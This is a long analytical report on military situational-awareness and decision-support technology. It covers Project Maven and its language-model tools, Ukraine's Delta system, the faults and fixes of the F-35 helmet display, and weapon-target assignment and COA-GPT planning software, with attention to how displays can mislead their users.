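Computer vision finds objects in images, while a language model lets staff ask about the results in ordinary words. An officer could ask which vehicles have visited a certain depot more than twice this week, a question that might otherwise take an analyst hours to answer. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. He also said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action, work that is much harder to check.

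The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list several such tools. One answers questions about documents that users upload. Another provides assistants that draw on the organisation's own information, and a third lets people build small programs around a language model without writing code. A fourth helps with the slow legal work of deciding which intelligence the United States may release to allies. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. That is one person's estimate, and it leaves open whether the extra speed came with more mistakes.

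Anthropic's Claude was the first of these models in Maven. In 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He named two replacements that Maven's users had tried, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. A month later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave a longer list of replacements for the Pentagon as a whole, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s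 AI* (Stan, 2026). His list included Google's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which organisations can run on their own computers.

Sankar said the change had no operational impact, and Michael said users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster. Both have reasons to present the move as a success, and neither offered test results. Sankar added that people who build applications choose the model themselves. Two headquarters could therefore ask different models the same question about the same map and get different answers, which is another way that people who share a display can come to understand the situation differently.

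### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's value is a comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that the XVIII Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in that war. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, while the 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000 staff.

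The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020. One of its generals, quoted by MeriTalk, described the original task as taking in data, using AI to identify potential targets and passing them digitally to a unit that could fire. The exercises began with simple simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets.

No published measurement supports the word "match". Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Their paper describes how the army and its suppliers built Maven. It does not give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate for either cell, and it does not say who made the comparison. "Matched" probably refers to speed or volume, because General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency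 of targeting.

Later writers have made the claim sound firmer. CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, and a 2026 CSET study says the 20-person team accomplished what had required 2,000 people in 2003. Both rely on Probasco's paper, so they add no new evidence.

The headcounts may not be comparable either. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, not the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers in Scarlet Dragon or the people at the 21 or more firms that helped to develop the software. The 2003 staff faced a real enemy who hid and moved among civilians. Satellites and communications also improved in the twenty years between the two cells, independently of Maven. A large reduction in staff is still plausible. Even if a fair count raised the 20 to 200, the corps would have needed only a tenth of the 2003 staff.

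Other claims are larger and no better documented. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a thousandfold reduction, from 4,000 hours of work to four. The Scarlet Dragon comparison implies a hundredfold reduction. According to Probasco, Army leaders want to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. None of these figures measures whether the decisions would be good.

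### Who builds it, who runs it and who uses it

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to help analysts with drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes the recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays the models' output alongside other data.

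Palantir is one of many suppliers. For Scarlet Dragon, the contractor ECS Federal added and dropped companies in 90-day cycles of development and testing. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Maxar and small computer-vision firms took part, and suppliers sometimes competed on the same task. Palantir began as one of these companies and became joint lead contractor as the main supplier of the screens and workflow software.

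The system has spread quickly. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, gave later figures of about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the increase partly to the war in Iran.

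Those totals do not measure how many people rely on Maven daily. Since 1 October 2026, Marine Corps units at every level have had instructions to give authorised personnel their own accounts, and some of those accounts may see little use. Stenson (2026) reported in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* that the Army planned an eight-hour standard operator course. Soldiers can learn a map's controls in that time, but they probably need longer to learn when to distrust it.

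In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. That status gives a system its own place in the budget and more stable funding. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Three weeks after it, Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, described Maven as still evolving into the centre of American command and control, and did not mention a completed transition. Palantir's Maven contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

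Feinberg's memo also put the whole system under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which had shared the work with the NGA. In November 2026 that office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged it to publish more about itself, as its predecessor did. Their request matters because so many of the figures about Maven come from officials' speeches.

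### Joining up the services, and the data that is missing

Maven is now central to a larger plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. CJADC2 is meant to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the American services and their main allies, so that, for example, a Navy radar could guide an Army missile. No single product provides this capability. The Pentagon has pursued it in some form since 2019, and its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a companion system for managing battles.

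The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them, according to CSIS's summary. The report also found that the services were duplicating each other's work, restrictive rules kept data separate, and organisations knew little of what others had learned from their experiments. Making Maven the common platform could reduce the duplication, but it does not supply the goals needed to measure the plan's progress.

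The complaint about data fits what CSET found when it examined two military processes beyond targeting. These were the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery and missile units and the planning of daily air missions, which traditionally starts 72 hours ahead. In both cases, the main obstacle was getting the data rather than developing the software. Much of the information existed only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that each unit had designed itself.

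Suppose a battery reports on a slide that it has eleven missiles left. The number is correct and the right people have seen it, but the mapping software can't use it, so a planner elsewhere may assign that battery fifteen targets. Better software would not fix this unless people first agreed on a format and got permission to share the count.

Two cases are not enough to show that data is the main obstacle everywhere. Targeting depends largely on imagery that is already digital, and Mazol called secure computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. But Stanley's remarks at the same conference, reported by Harper, support CSET's argument. Stanley said that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses but not good at understanding its data architecture as a whole or tying in its supply chains.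 American commanders may therefore have less complete information about their own ammunition than about enemy vehicles.

### Delta and NATO's Maven

Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that flew drones for the army, and the defence ministry later took over its development. The Ukrainian government approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023. Delta opens in a web browser on a laptop, tablet or phone, and it combines drone video and satellite images with reports from troops. A platoon that spots a tank can mark it on a map that neighbouring units and its brigade also see.

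Such wide access makes a picture richer but also easier to attack. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that someone had used a compromised defence ministry email account to send Delta's users fake security updates, which installed software that stole files. An intruder inside such a system could learn where Ukrainian units were, or perhaps add false enemy units.

NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025, for the command that plans and runs the alliance's operations. The alliance said the purchase took six months from the statement of need, which is very fast by its standards. Filling the map may take longer, because each NATO member decides what intelligence it will release to the others, whereas Ukraine can order its own brigades to report to Delta. A NATO headquarters may therefore see much less than Central Command, even with the same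 software.

### How a picture misleads

The most common fault in the picture is outdated information. A truck that a drone last saw twenty minutes ago, driving at 10 metres per second, could now be 12 km away, but its symbol may still sit at one exact point. Fusion software eventually drops a moving track, but entries that people make by hand, such as a depot, a checkpoint or the purpose of a building, do not expire on their own. A building that an analyst correctly marked as a barracks five years ago may now be a clinic, but its symbol looks the same as one added this morning.

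Civilians are the people most likely to be missing from the picture. Friendly units report their own positions, and detection models search for enemy vehicles, but a family in a farmhouse does not transmit its location and a camera cannot see through the roof. Maven's screen is supposed to include civilian populations, but a layer based on a census would show only the usual number of residents and miss people who fled there last night. None of the measures CSIS lists for comparing weapons concerns who is near the target, though its list may be incomplete. An officer who knows the area may remember the farmhouse, but one working quickly from the map could take the blank ground around a target as evidence that nobody is there.

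Symbols also make a map look more certain than the reports behind it. NATO's standard set has a dashed outline for an enemy whose identity is only suspected, and it allows small text for the time and reliability of a report, though users can hide the text when the map gets crowded. The set does not distinguish at a glance between a probability of 0.6 and one of 0.9. If a map has 40 enemy symbols, and each is independently 80 per cent likely to be right, on average eight are wrong, and the chance that all 40 are right is roughly one in 7,500.

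The picture can look better when detection gets worse. If fog stops a model from recognising vehicles, fewer boxes appear, and staff at a headquarters far from the fog may think the enemy has withdrawn. The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed this kind of decline because they were working closely with the algorithms, whereas someone who sees only the final map has less information for spotting it.

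A common picture also spreads mistakes to everyone who uses it. When staff copied detections between eight or nine systems, they lost time and introduced errors, but they sometimes had two versions to compare. If an analyst wrongly confirms a tanker as a launcher on a map that every headquarters shares, every headquarters will see a launcher and have no second map to check it against. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That may be true, but the public evidence consists of staff numbers and target counts, with no comparison of errors before and after.

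Designers could make some of these faults visible. Symbols could fade as their data ages, a moving track could sit inside a circle that grows until the next sighting, and shading could mark ground that no sensor has covered for an hour. Each addition clutters the screen, and a commander short of time will be tempted to turn it off. The shading seems the most worth keeping, because without it an unsearched valley looks the same on the screen as an empty one.

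## The pilot's helmet display: fused sensor data in one person's view

A fighter pilot also has more sensor data than anyone could read, and has to make sense of it alone while flying the aircraft. A helmet-mounted display projects flight data and sensor images onto the pilot's visor, aligned with where the pilot is looking. A symbol for an enemy aircraft appears over the patch of sky where that aircraft should be, so the pilot does not have to look down at a map and work out the direction.

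The American F-35 depends unusually heavily on its pilot's helmet. Most fighters have a head-up display, a pane of glass fixed in front of the pilot that shows speed, height and aiming marks against the view ahead. The F-35 is the first tactical fighter in 50 years without one, according to Avionics Today's *F-35 Gen III Helmet a Generational Leap in Technology* (2015). Its pilot needs the helmet to fly the aircraft as well as to find targets, so a helmet fault that would be a nuisance in another fighter can be dangerous.

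### From six cameras to one visor

The F-35 has six infrared cameras, called the distributed aperture system, that sit flush with its skin and point in fixed directions. They cover the whole sphere around the aircraft, including below and behind it. A computer stitches their images into one continuous picture.

A tracker measures which way the helmet is pointing. A transmitter in the seat creates a magnetic field, sensors in the helmet detect changes in the field as the head moves, and an optical tracker keeps the measurement accurate. The computer selects the part of the sphere that the pilot is facing, and the helmet projects it onto the visor. Each eye gets an identical image focused at infinity, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *HMDS Helmet Mounted Display System*, so the pilot can look from a symbol to a distant aircraft without refocusing.

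A pilot wearing the helmet can look down and see the ground through the cockpit floor, which is useful when hovering over a landing spot. But one pilot pointed out in Air & Space Magazine's *Super Helmet* that rolling the aircraft and looking out of the side gives the same view.

Technicians measure the pilot's eyes and place the helmet's optics within two millimetres of the centre of each pupil. Shaping the liner to the pilot's head takes four hours over two days. In 2017 each helmet cost at least $400,000.

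The projected image is 30 degrees by 40, or about 3 per cent of the sphere that the cameras cover. The pilot can look in any direction but depends on the software to point out threats outside the image. Colour was technically difficult, so the symbols are all green and designers distinguish them by shape, flashing and cross-hatching. A diamond marks a possible target and a circle marks one that the pilot has designated.

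Earlier helmets did much less. The Joint Helmet Mounted Cueing System, which many American fighter pilots wore before the F-35, puts aiming symbols in a 20-degree circle over the right eye. The pilot can point a missile or sensor at a target by looking at it, but gets no sensor video or flight data, according to Avionics Today. In its 2004 report *Joint Helmet Mounted Cueing System (JHMCS)*, the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, rated the system effective by day but not reliable enough. In Europe, pilots of the Typhoon and the Gripen wear BAE Systems' Striker, which has separate inner and outer shells. Both aircraft also have a head-up display to fall back on.

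### What the symbols stand for

The video is close to a raw view of the world. The symbols over it are mostly tracks from the aircraft's fusion software.

The software also decides where to point the sensors next. When an infrared camera detects something, the software points the radar along the same line to measure the range. The radar covers only about a quarter of the sphere around the aircraft, so if a target flies out of that area, the cameras keep tracking it until the radar can pick it up again. All this takes little or no action by the pilot, according to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012), which draws on Mike Skaff, the principal engineer for the cockpit interface. Skaff justifies this automation by saying that these jobs are laborious for a pilot and easy for a computer.

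The F-35 can steer its radar beam electronically almost instantly, so an extra look takes little time. But the other sensors also check false detections. If a camera mistakes sunlit cloud for an aircraft, the radar searches empty sky, and a camera with many false alarms would waste a good deal of the radar's time.

F-35s also share their fused tracks over a data link. If an enemy jams one aircraft's radar, its pilot can still see targets that another F-35 has detected. SLDinfo counts it as an advantage that every F-35 pilot in the area sees the same picture. However, a false track can spread to the whole formation, as it can with a headquarters map.

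Don Bolling, a manager at Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, told Avionics Today that a pilot doesn't necessarily know whether information comes from the infrared cameras, the targeting camera or the radar. He meant this as praise for the design. The design saves the pilot from comparing three displays at 900 km/h, but a track based on one weak detection could look much like one based on matching detections from three sensors.

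The separate sensors remain available. The pilot can switch the infrared video on or off and study a target on the large cockpit screen. Engineers also added a control that lets only one sensor's track through, because they worried that test pilots could not otherwise check one sensor without input from the others. A pilot has time to use such controls on a quiet patrol but probably not in a fight.

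### The cost of a few hundredths of a second

The tracker, computer and projector all take time, so the visor shows a picture drawn for where the head was pointing a moment ago. While the head is turning, the symbols drift in the direction of the turn, away from the objects they mark. The size of the error is simple to calculate:

angular error = speed of head turn × delay

Suppose a pilot turns their head at 100 degrees a second to look at an aircraft 5 km away, and the display is 50 milliseconds late. The symbol marking the aircraft will be 5 degrees off, which is about 440 m at that distance, or 29 times the length of a 15 m aircraft. These figures are illustrative, but in *Latency Requirements for Head-Worn Display S/EVS Applications*, a 2004 NASA paper, Bailey, Arthur and Williams say that 100 degrees a second is by no means excessive even for an airline pilot.

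A Pentagon review that leaked in late 2011 revealed the F-35's real specification for display delay. The specification called for less than 40 milliseconds for the infrared video and less than 30 for basic symbols, but the reviewers found about 130 and 50, according to AINonline's *BAE Drives Dual Approach To Fixing F-35 Helmet Display Issues* (2012). A year later, DOT&E reported a video delay of 133 milliseconds and compared it with a different limit of 150, derived from studies of human performance. The table applies the same head turn and distance to each figure.

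| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Error at 100 degrees a second | Offset at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | Limit that Bailey and colleagues proposed for airliners | 2° | 175 m |
| 30 ms | F-35 specification, symbols | 3° | 260 m |
| 40 ms | F-35 specification, infrared video | 4° | 350 m |
| 50 ms | F-35 symbols in the 2011 review | 5° | 440 m |
| 130 ms | F-35 infrared video in the 2011 review | 13° | 1,150 m |
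| 150 ms | Maximum that DOT&E cited in 2012 | 15° | 1,340 m |

The table assumes that the whole delay affects how the picture follows the head. The error in the video is smaller if the computer waits until late in the process to choose which part of the sphere to show, using a fresh measurement of where the head is pointing. The limits of 40 and 150 milliseconds may also cover different things. Video passes through several processors between camera and eye, and the helmet accounts for only part of the delay, so we can't conclude from the two figures that the Pentagon simply relaxed its standard.

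Even so, 150 milliseconds is generous. Bailey and colleagues cite an earlier proposal for helmet displays that rated 50 milliseconds as preferred, 100 as marginal and 150 as unacceptable. They considered those ratings too lenient for their purpose, because the pilots in the underlying test had a blurry display and had changed how they moved their heads to cope with the lag. Matching the accuracy of a head-up display, whose symbols have to stay within 0.286 degrees of the right place, would be far harder. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the delay would have to be less than 2.5 milliseconds when the head turns at 100 degrees a second, and no helmet in their survey came close to that.

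A symbol can also drift away from its target if the video and the symbols have different delays. If the video is 130 milliseconds late and the symbols are 50 milliseconds late, a box could appear 8 degrees away from the infrared image of the aircraft it is supposed to surround while the pilot's head is moving.

The error disappears a fraction of a second after the head stops, and pilots usually keep their heads still to aim. This probably explains why a large calculated error can bother pilots less than expected. Delay matters more when the pilot has to keep looking around while controlling the aircraft precisely, as in a vertical landing on a ship at night.

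Software can hide some of the delay by predicting where the head will be. If the head is turning steadily at 100 degrees a second, the computer can cancel a 50-millisecond lag by drawing the picture 5 degrees further round. But when the head stops suddenly, the prediction overshoots, and for an instant the symbols are up to 5 degrees off on the other side. The F-35 helmet uses some prediction, and its makers told Avionics Today that they could never reduce the lag to zero. Bailey and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people noticed prediction more easily as the amount of it increased.

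Bailey and colleagues also suggest a simple way for a pilot to check the delay in the cockpit. The display shows a symbol that should stay still against the world, between two marks. The pilot swings their head from side to side, faster and faster, until the lagging symbol touches the marks. If the marks are 3 degrees from the centre and the head is moving at 60 degrees a second, the delay is 3 ÷ 60, or 50 milliseconds. Regular checks are worthwhile because a software upgrade elsewhere in the aircraft can unintentionally increase the delay.

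### Faults and fixes

Delay was one of five problems that DOT&E listed when it called the helmet deficient in its report for 2012. Vibration made the symbols jitter, and under some flight conditions pilots could not use them at all. The night camera was not sharp enough. The alignment between helmet and aircraft varied from one aircraft to the next. Stray light, known as "green glow", made it harder to see through the visor in the dark. The Washington Times (2013) reported that pilots in a training evaluation that year had similar complaints, including blurred or double vision and a displayed horizon that did not line up with the real one.

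The night camera's acuity was about 20/70, compared with 20/25 for the night-vision goggles that other pilots wore, so a pilot using the camera would have to be nearly three times closer to make out the same detail. Lockheed Martin hired BAE to develop a second helmet with clip-on goggles in case the original could not be fixed.

Carey (2014) reported in *F-35 Pilots Will Begin Flying Improved 'Gen 3' Helmet* that engineers reduced the jitter by adding small motion sensors to the helmet and filtering out the vibration. Such filters need careful tuning, because smoothing the signal from a head tracker also delays it. Carey also quoted a Marine test pilot, Matthew Kelly, who said the delay was less of a problem than testers had expected, because they had formed their early judgements before pilots had flown much with the infrared cameras.

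The third-generation helmet reached operational F-35s in 2015. Test pilots reported less jitter and delay, proper alignment and a better night camera, according to DOT&E findings that FlightGlobal quoted. In April 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the lag had been dealt with, according to Air & Space Magazine. This is good evidence that the helmet improved, but it consists of pilots' impressions and official statements. No later measurement of the lag in milliseconds seems to be public.

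The green glow lasted longer. DOT&E first attributed it to light from the cockpit screens leaking into the helmet. At the end of 2016, two reports on the glow were still open in the most serious category. The greatest concern was landing on an aircraft carrier at night, when a pilot has to pick out faint lights on a dark ship. Janes reported that the remedy was a display made of organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), and that the first deliveries had gone to the Navy and Marine Corps. Each dot in an OLED display makes its own light and can switch off completely. This remedy suggests that the helmet's own display had been part of the problem.

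The night camera also had problems. In November 2016, something obscured a test pilot's night-vision picture during a vertical landing on the assault ship *USS America*. The pilot landed safely, but an engineer at the test judged the picture unsatisfactory for any operation close to the ship.

A better helmet could not correct false tracks, because they came from the sensors and the fusion software. In 2014 DOT&E's director, Michael Gilmore, called the fusion of data from the aircraft's own sensors and outside sources "still deficient". The infrared cameras also produced many false alarms and false tracks, according to Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems*. The same type of camera had tracked a space rocket from 800 miles away in a 2010 trial, but a rocket is extremely bright in infrared, and the trial did not test how well the software would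 reject other sources of heat.

Around 2016, F-35 pilots were still seeing one target as two because the software had not matched the tracks from different sensors. Some switched sensors off to remove the duplicates, according to *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog that has long criticised the aircraft. This clears the display but loses the cross-checking that fusion is meant to provide. Pilots also asked each other over the radio which targets were real, according to The National Interest's *F-35* (2018). This check is slow, and it works poorly unless the other pilot has a separate view of the target rather than the same shared track.

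It is hard to tell from public documents how much of this remains. The F-35 finished its initial operational tests in September 2023, but DOT&E put its findings on combat effectiveness in a classified report, according to its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. POGO's *F-35 Still No Finish Line in Sight* reports that details of problems with the helmet display's gunsight are also classified.

The most recent public assessment, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, appeared in March 2026 and covers the year to September 2025. It lists no helmet faults, but the software that supplies the helmet had major problems. The programme fielded no new combat capability that year. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on one software version, six of them in the most serious category, and many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. Pilots sometimes had to reset the mission systems in flight, which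 DOT&E warned could have severe consequences in combat. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the maintenance system does not record resets automatically and pilots tend not to report them. The latest version testers received was more stable.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) likewise describes years of delay and rising costs in the aircraft's upgrade programme. Despite these problems, F-35s were flying combat missions over Iran when DOT&E's report came out, according to Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026).

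### Disorientation, clutter and attention

A display that works as designed can still cause trouble for its wearer, partly because the inner ear senses a turn of the head immediately and the display may show it a moment later.

Bailey and colleagues reviewed several experiments that show how people react to this mismatch. In one, researchers raised the total delay in helicopter pilots' helmet displays from about 50 milliseconds to as much as 350. As the delay grew, the pilots moved their heads less, especially from side to side, and reported that large head turns increased disorientation and workload. Long delays also left them feeling unwell after flights that required a lot of head movement. In another study, three of seven people who drove an armoured vehicle using a head-mounted display became motion sick and withdrew.

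Adding up to 250 milliseconds of delay made no difference to how sick people felt when they sat in a stationary chair. Delay was also not the only possible cause of the problems in the helicopter and driver studies, because the helicopter display was very blurry and the drivers' display did not tilt the picture when the vehicle tilted. Real motion seems to make delay harder to tolerate, but the studies do not give a threshold that would apply to the F-35.

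The F-35's cameras let the pilot look in every direction, but a pilot who has learned to avoid quick head turns will use that ability less. The problem should be smaller by day, because the pilot also sees the real world around and through the visor with no delay. At night the infrared picture may be nearly all the pilot can see.

Clutter is a separate problem. POGO reported that during weapons tests, pilots called the helmet display "operationally unusable and potentially unsafe" because symbols hid targets on the ground. Symbols also blocked their view of airborne targets when they tried to fire short-range missiles. Even a small symbol drawn exactly in the right place can completely cover an aircraft 5 km away, because a 15-metre aircraft seen from the side at that distance is only about 0.17 degrees wide. Pilots can remove symbols with controls on the stick and throttle, but they have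 to know which symbols they can do without.

Symbols can also distract a pilot from the outside view without blocking it. In a NASA simulator study that Fischer, Haines and Price published in 1980, some airline pilots landing with a head-up display were concentrating on the symbols and failed to notice another aircraft in plain view on the runway ahead. Putting two kinds of information in the same line of sight reduces eye movement, but it doesn't ensure that a person takes in both.

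Later simulator work found that pilots divided their attention better when symbols appeared to be part of the scene outside, like signs beside the runway. A helmet can draw such symbols if they stay in place when the head moves, so reducing display delay may help with attention as well as aim. But these experiments mostly used fixed head-up displays, which a pilot can look away from. Helmet symbols follow the pilot's gaze, which might make it harder to divide attention. The F-35's public test reports do not measure this effect.

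### One pilot, and a few seconds

Headquarters staff who doubt a symbol can phone the brigade that reported it or send another drone, but a pilot often has no time for that. A missile fired from 9 km away at an average speed of 900 metres per second arrives in 10 seconds. When the F-35's infrared cameras detect a launch, a voice announces its direction and a symbol appears on the visor around the missile. The pilot has to turn, look and start to evade within those 10 seconds, without first checking which sensor raised the alarm.

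A pilot can sometimes look outside and see the object that a symbol represents, while a headquarters sees the truck under the trees only through its sensors. If the display puts two symbols over one aircraft, the pilot can see that there is only one aircraft. A smoke trail under the missile symbol confirms the warning, but clear sky does not disprove it, because a missile stops leaving smoke once its motor burns out. These checks give the pilot some protection against accepting whatever the machine displays.

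This visual check works only at short range and in good light. At 50 km, a 15-metre aircraft is about the size of the finest detail a person with normal eyesight can make out, and in practice pilots lose sight of other aircraft at much shorter distances. The F-35's designers meant it to strike from far enough away that the enemy never sees it, so its pilot will usually not see the enemy either in the fights it was built for. The infrared video may not be an independent check, because the false track may have come from the same cameras. Given time to look, a person might still recognise a cloud that the software had mistaken for an aircraft.

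## Decision support: how software proposes courses of action

A pilot or a headquarters that fully understands the situation still has to choose what to do. Decision-support systems often propose courses of action, which are plans that assign forces, routes, timing and weapons to a task. Such software has existed since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Early versions relied on elaborate decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

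### From a picture to a proposal

Suppose the map shows the missile launcher parked near a farmhouse, and the commander has several aircraft that could reach it. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how the US Air Force divides the planning into three functions. The first identifies possible actions against the target, such as bombing it, jamming its radio or watching it. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action. The third adds the support that the best match needs, such as a refuelling aircraft and something to suppress air defences along the route.

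To compare plans, the software needs an objective and constraints. The objective is a quantity to maximize or minimize, such as the expected number of targets destroyed. Constraints are limits that no plan may break, such as an aircraft's fuel or the rules of engagement. The software searches through possible plans, discards those that break a constraint, scores the rest by the objective and displays the best few.

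Designers have to decide which concerns to treat as constraints and which to include in the objective, the score used to rank plans. If protecting a farmhouse is a constraint, the software rejects every plan that would drop a bomb within, say, 300 metres of it. If danger to the farmhouse only lowers a plan's score, the software will still propose plans that endanger it whenever the target is valuable enough. Both designs produce a list of plans, and an officer reading the list may not know which rule the software used.

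How software displays its options can also affect the decision. A ranked list, like Maven's ranking of aircraft by time or fuel, does not show whether the top option is much better than the second or only slightly better. *Stop Saying "AI"* warns that framing effects can undermine careful judgement. For example, a plan with "an 80 per cent chance of success" may sound better than one that "fails one time in five", although the odds are identical.

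### Pairing weapons with targets

Mathematicians have studied matching weapons to targets more than any other part of planning. Suppose a commander has two weapons, each of which can fire once, and two equally important targets. Weapon 1 has a 0.9 chance of destroying target A and a 0.8 chance of destroying target B. Weapon 2 has a 0.8 chance against A but only 0.3 against B.

A simple method is to take the best single match first. That sends weapon 1 to A and weapon 2 to B, and the expected number of targets destroyed is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Sending weapon 1 to B and weapon 2 to A raises it to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Weapon 1 is slightly less effective against B than against A, but it is the only weapon that works well against B. The table compares all four possible plans, and its last column shows the results if cloud cuts weapon 2's chance against A to 0.1 and nothing else changes.

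| Plan | Expected targets destroyed, clear sky | Expected targets destroyed, cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 on A, weapon 2 on B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Weapon 1 on B, weapon 2 on A | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Both on A | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Both on B | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state the general problem as finding the assignment that minimises

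Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. Each weapon goes to exactly one target. The product is the chance that a target survives everything fired at it, so the whole expression is the total value expected to survive.

Somebody has to choose the values, and that choice can change which plan is best. If A is worth five times as much as B, the best plan becomes firing both weapons at A, with an expected gain of 4.9 compared with 4.8 for firing one at each.

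Two weapons can be assigned to two targets in only four ways, but ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets in ten billion ways. This assignment problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. According to Pytlak and colleagues, solving its basic form for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes, which is far too long during an air raid.

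Newer methods treat each combination of weapons that could be used against one target as a single option. They start with a small set of options and add others only if they would improve the plan. This lets them solve problems with more than 10,000 weapons and targets, but only if all the targets are known at the start.

In a real raid, new targets keep appearing. A plan that uses every interceptor on the first wave of drones may be the best response to that wave but leave nothing for the missiles behind it. Pytlak and colleagues therefore use a rolling method, in which the software plans several stages ahead, the defenders carry out the current stage, and then the software plans again with the latest information.

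### When the model leaves something out

In the cloudy version of the example, weapon 2 might have an infrared seeker that cannot see through the cloud. If the software has no weather data, it still recommends sending weapon 1 to B and weapon 2 to A, and displays 1.6. The true figure is 0.9, which is worse than the 1.2 from the plan the software ranked lower. The arithmetic is correct and the output is the same as on a clear day, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

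A more powerful optimiser does not correct errors in the figures it is given, and may make their effect worse. A figure that is too high makes every plan that relies on it look good, so the optimiser ranks those plans highest.

The formula also assumes that weapons miss independently. If so, two infrared missiles that each have an 80 per cent chance of destroying a target should together destroy it 96 per cent of the time. But if cloud causes every miss, both missiles fail on the same days, and the chance stays at 80 per cent. Fusing two tracks that share an error presents a similar problem.

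Designers could make some of these mistakes easier to catch by showing what a recommendation depends on. In the example, the recommended plan is better than the next-best plan only if weapon 2's chance against A is above 0.4. An officer who knows that the weapon needs a clear view could use the forecast to judge whether the chance is that high. This works only for factors that the model includes in some form, but it would give a reviewer more information than the number 1.6 alone.

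### Planners that work in words

Language models, unlike optimisers, can draft a plan from written orders without a table of probabilities. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built an early example, COA-GPT, at the US Army's research laboratory using OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave the model extracts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. The model returned several plans within seconds, each with a name, a purpose and a command for every unit. A user could pick one and ask for changes in ordinary language.

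Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. The task was to cross the bridges over a river, destroy the enemy and take an objective on the far side. They report that the system produced sound plans faster than an expert human or earlier game-playing software did.

The test was easier than a battle because the game's standard software controlled the enemy and mostly kept it in fixed defensive positions. The scoring added ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted ten for each friendly unit lost, so trading units one for one did not change the score. The human feedback was scripted, and the revised plans were partly the work of the person who wrote the script, since the second instruction explained how to divide the force and where to send each part.

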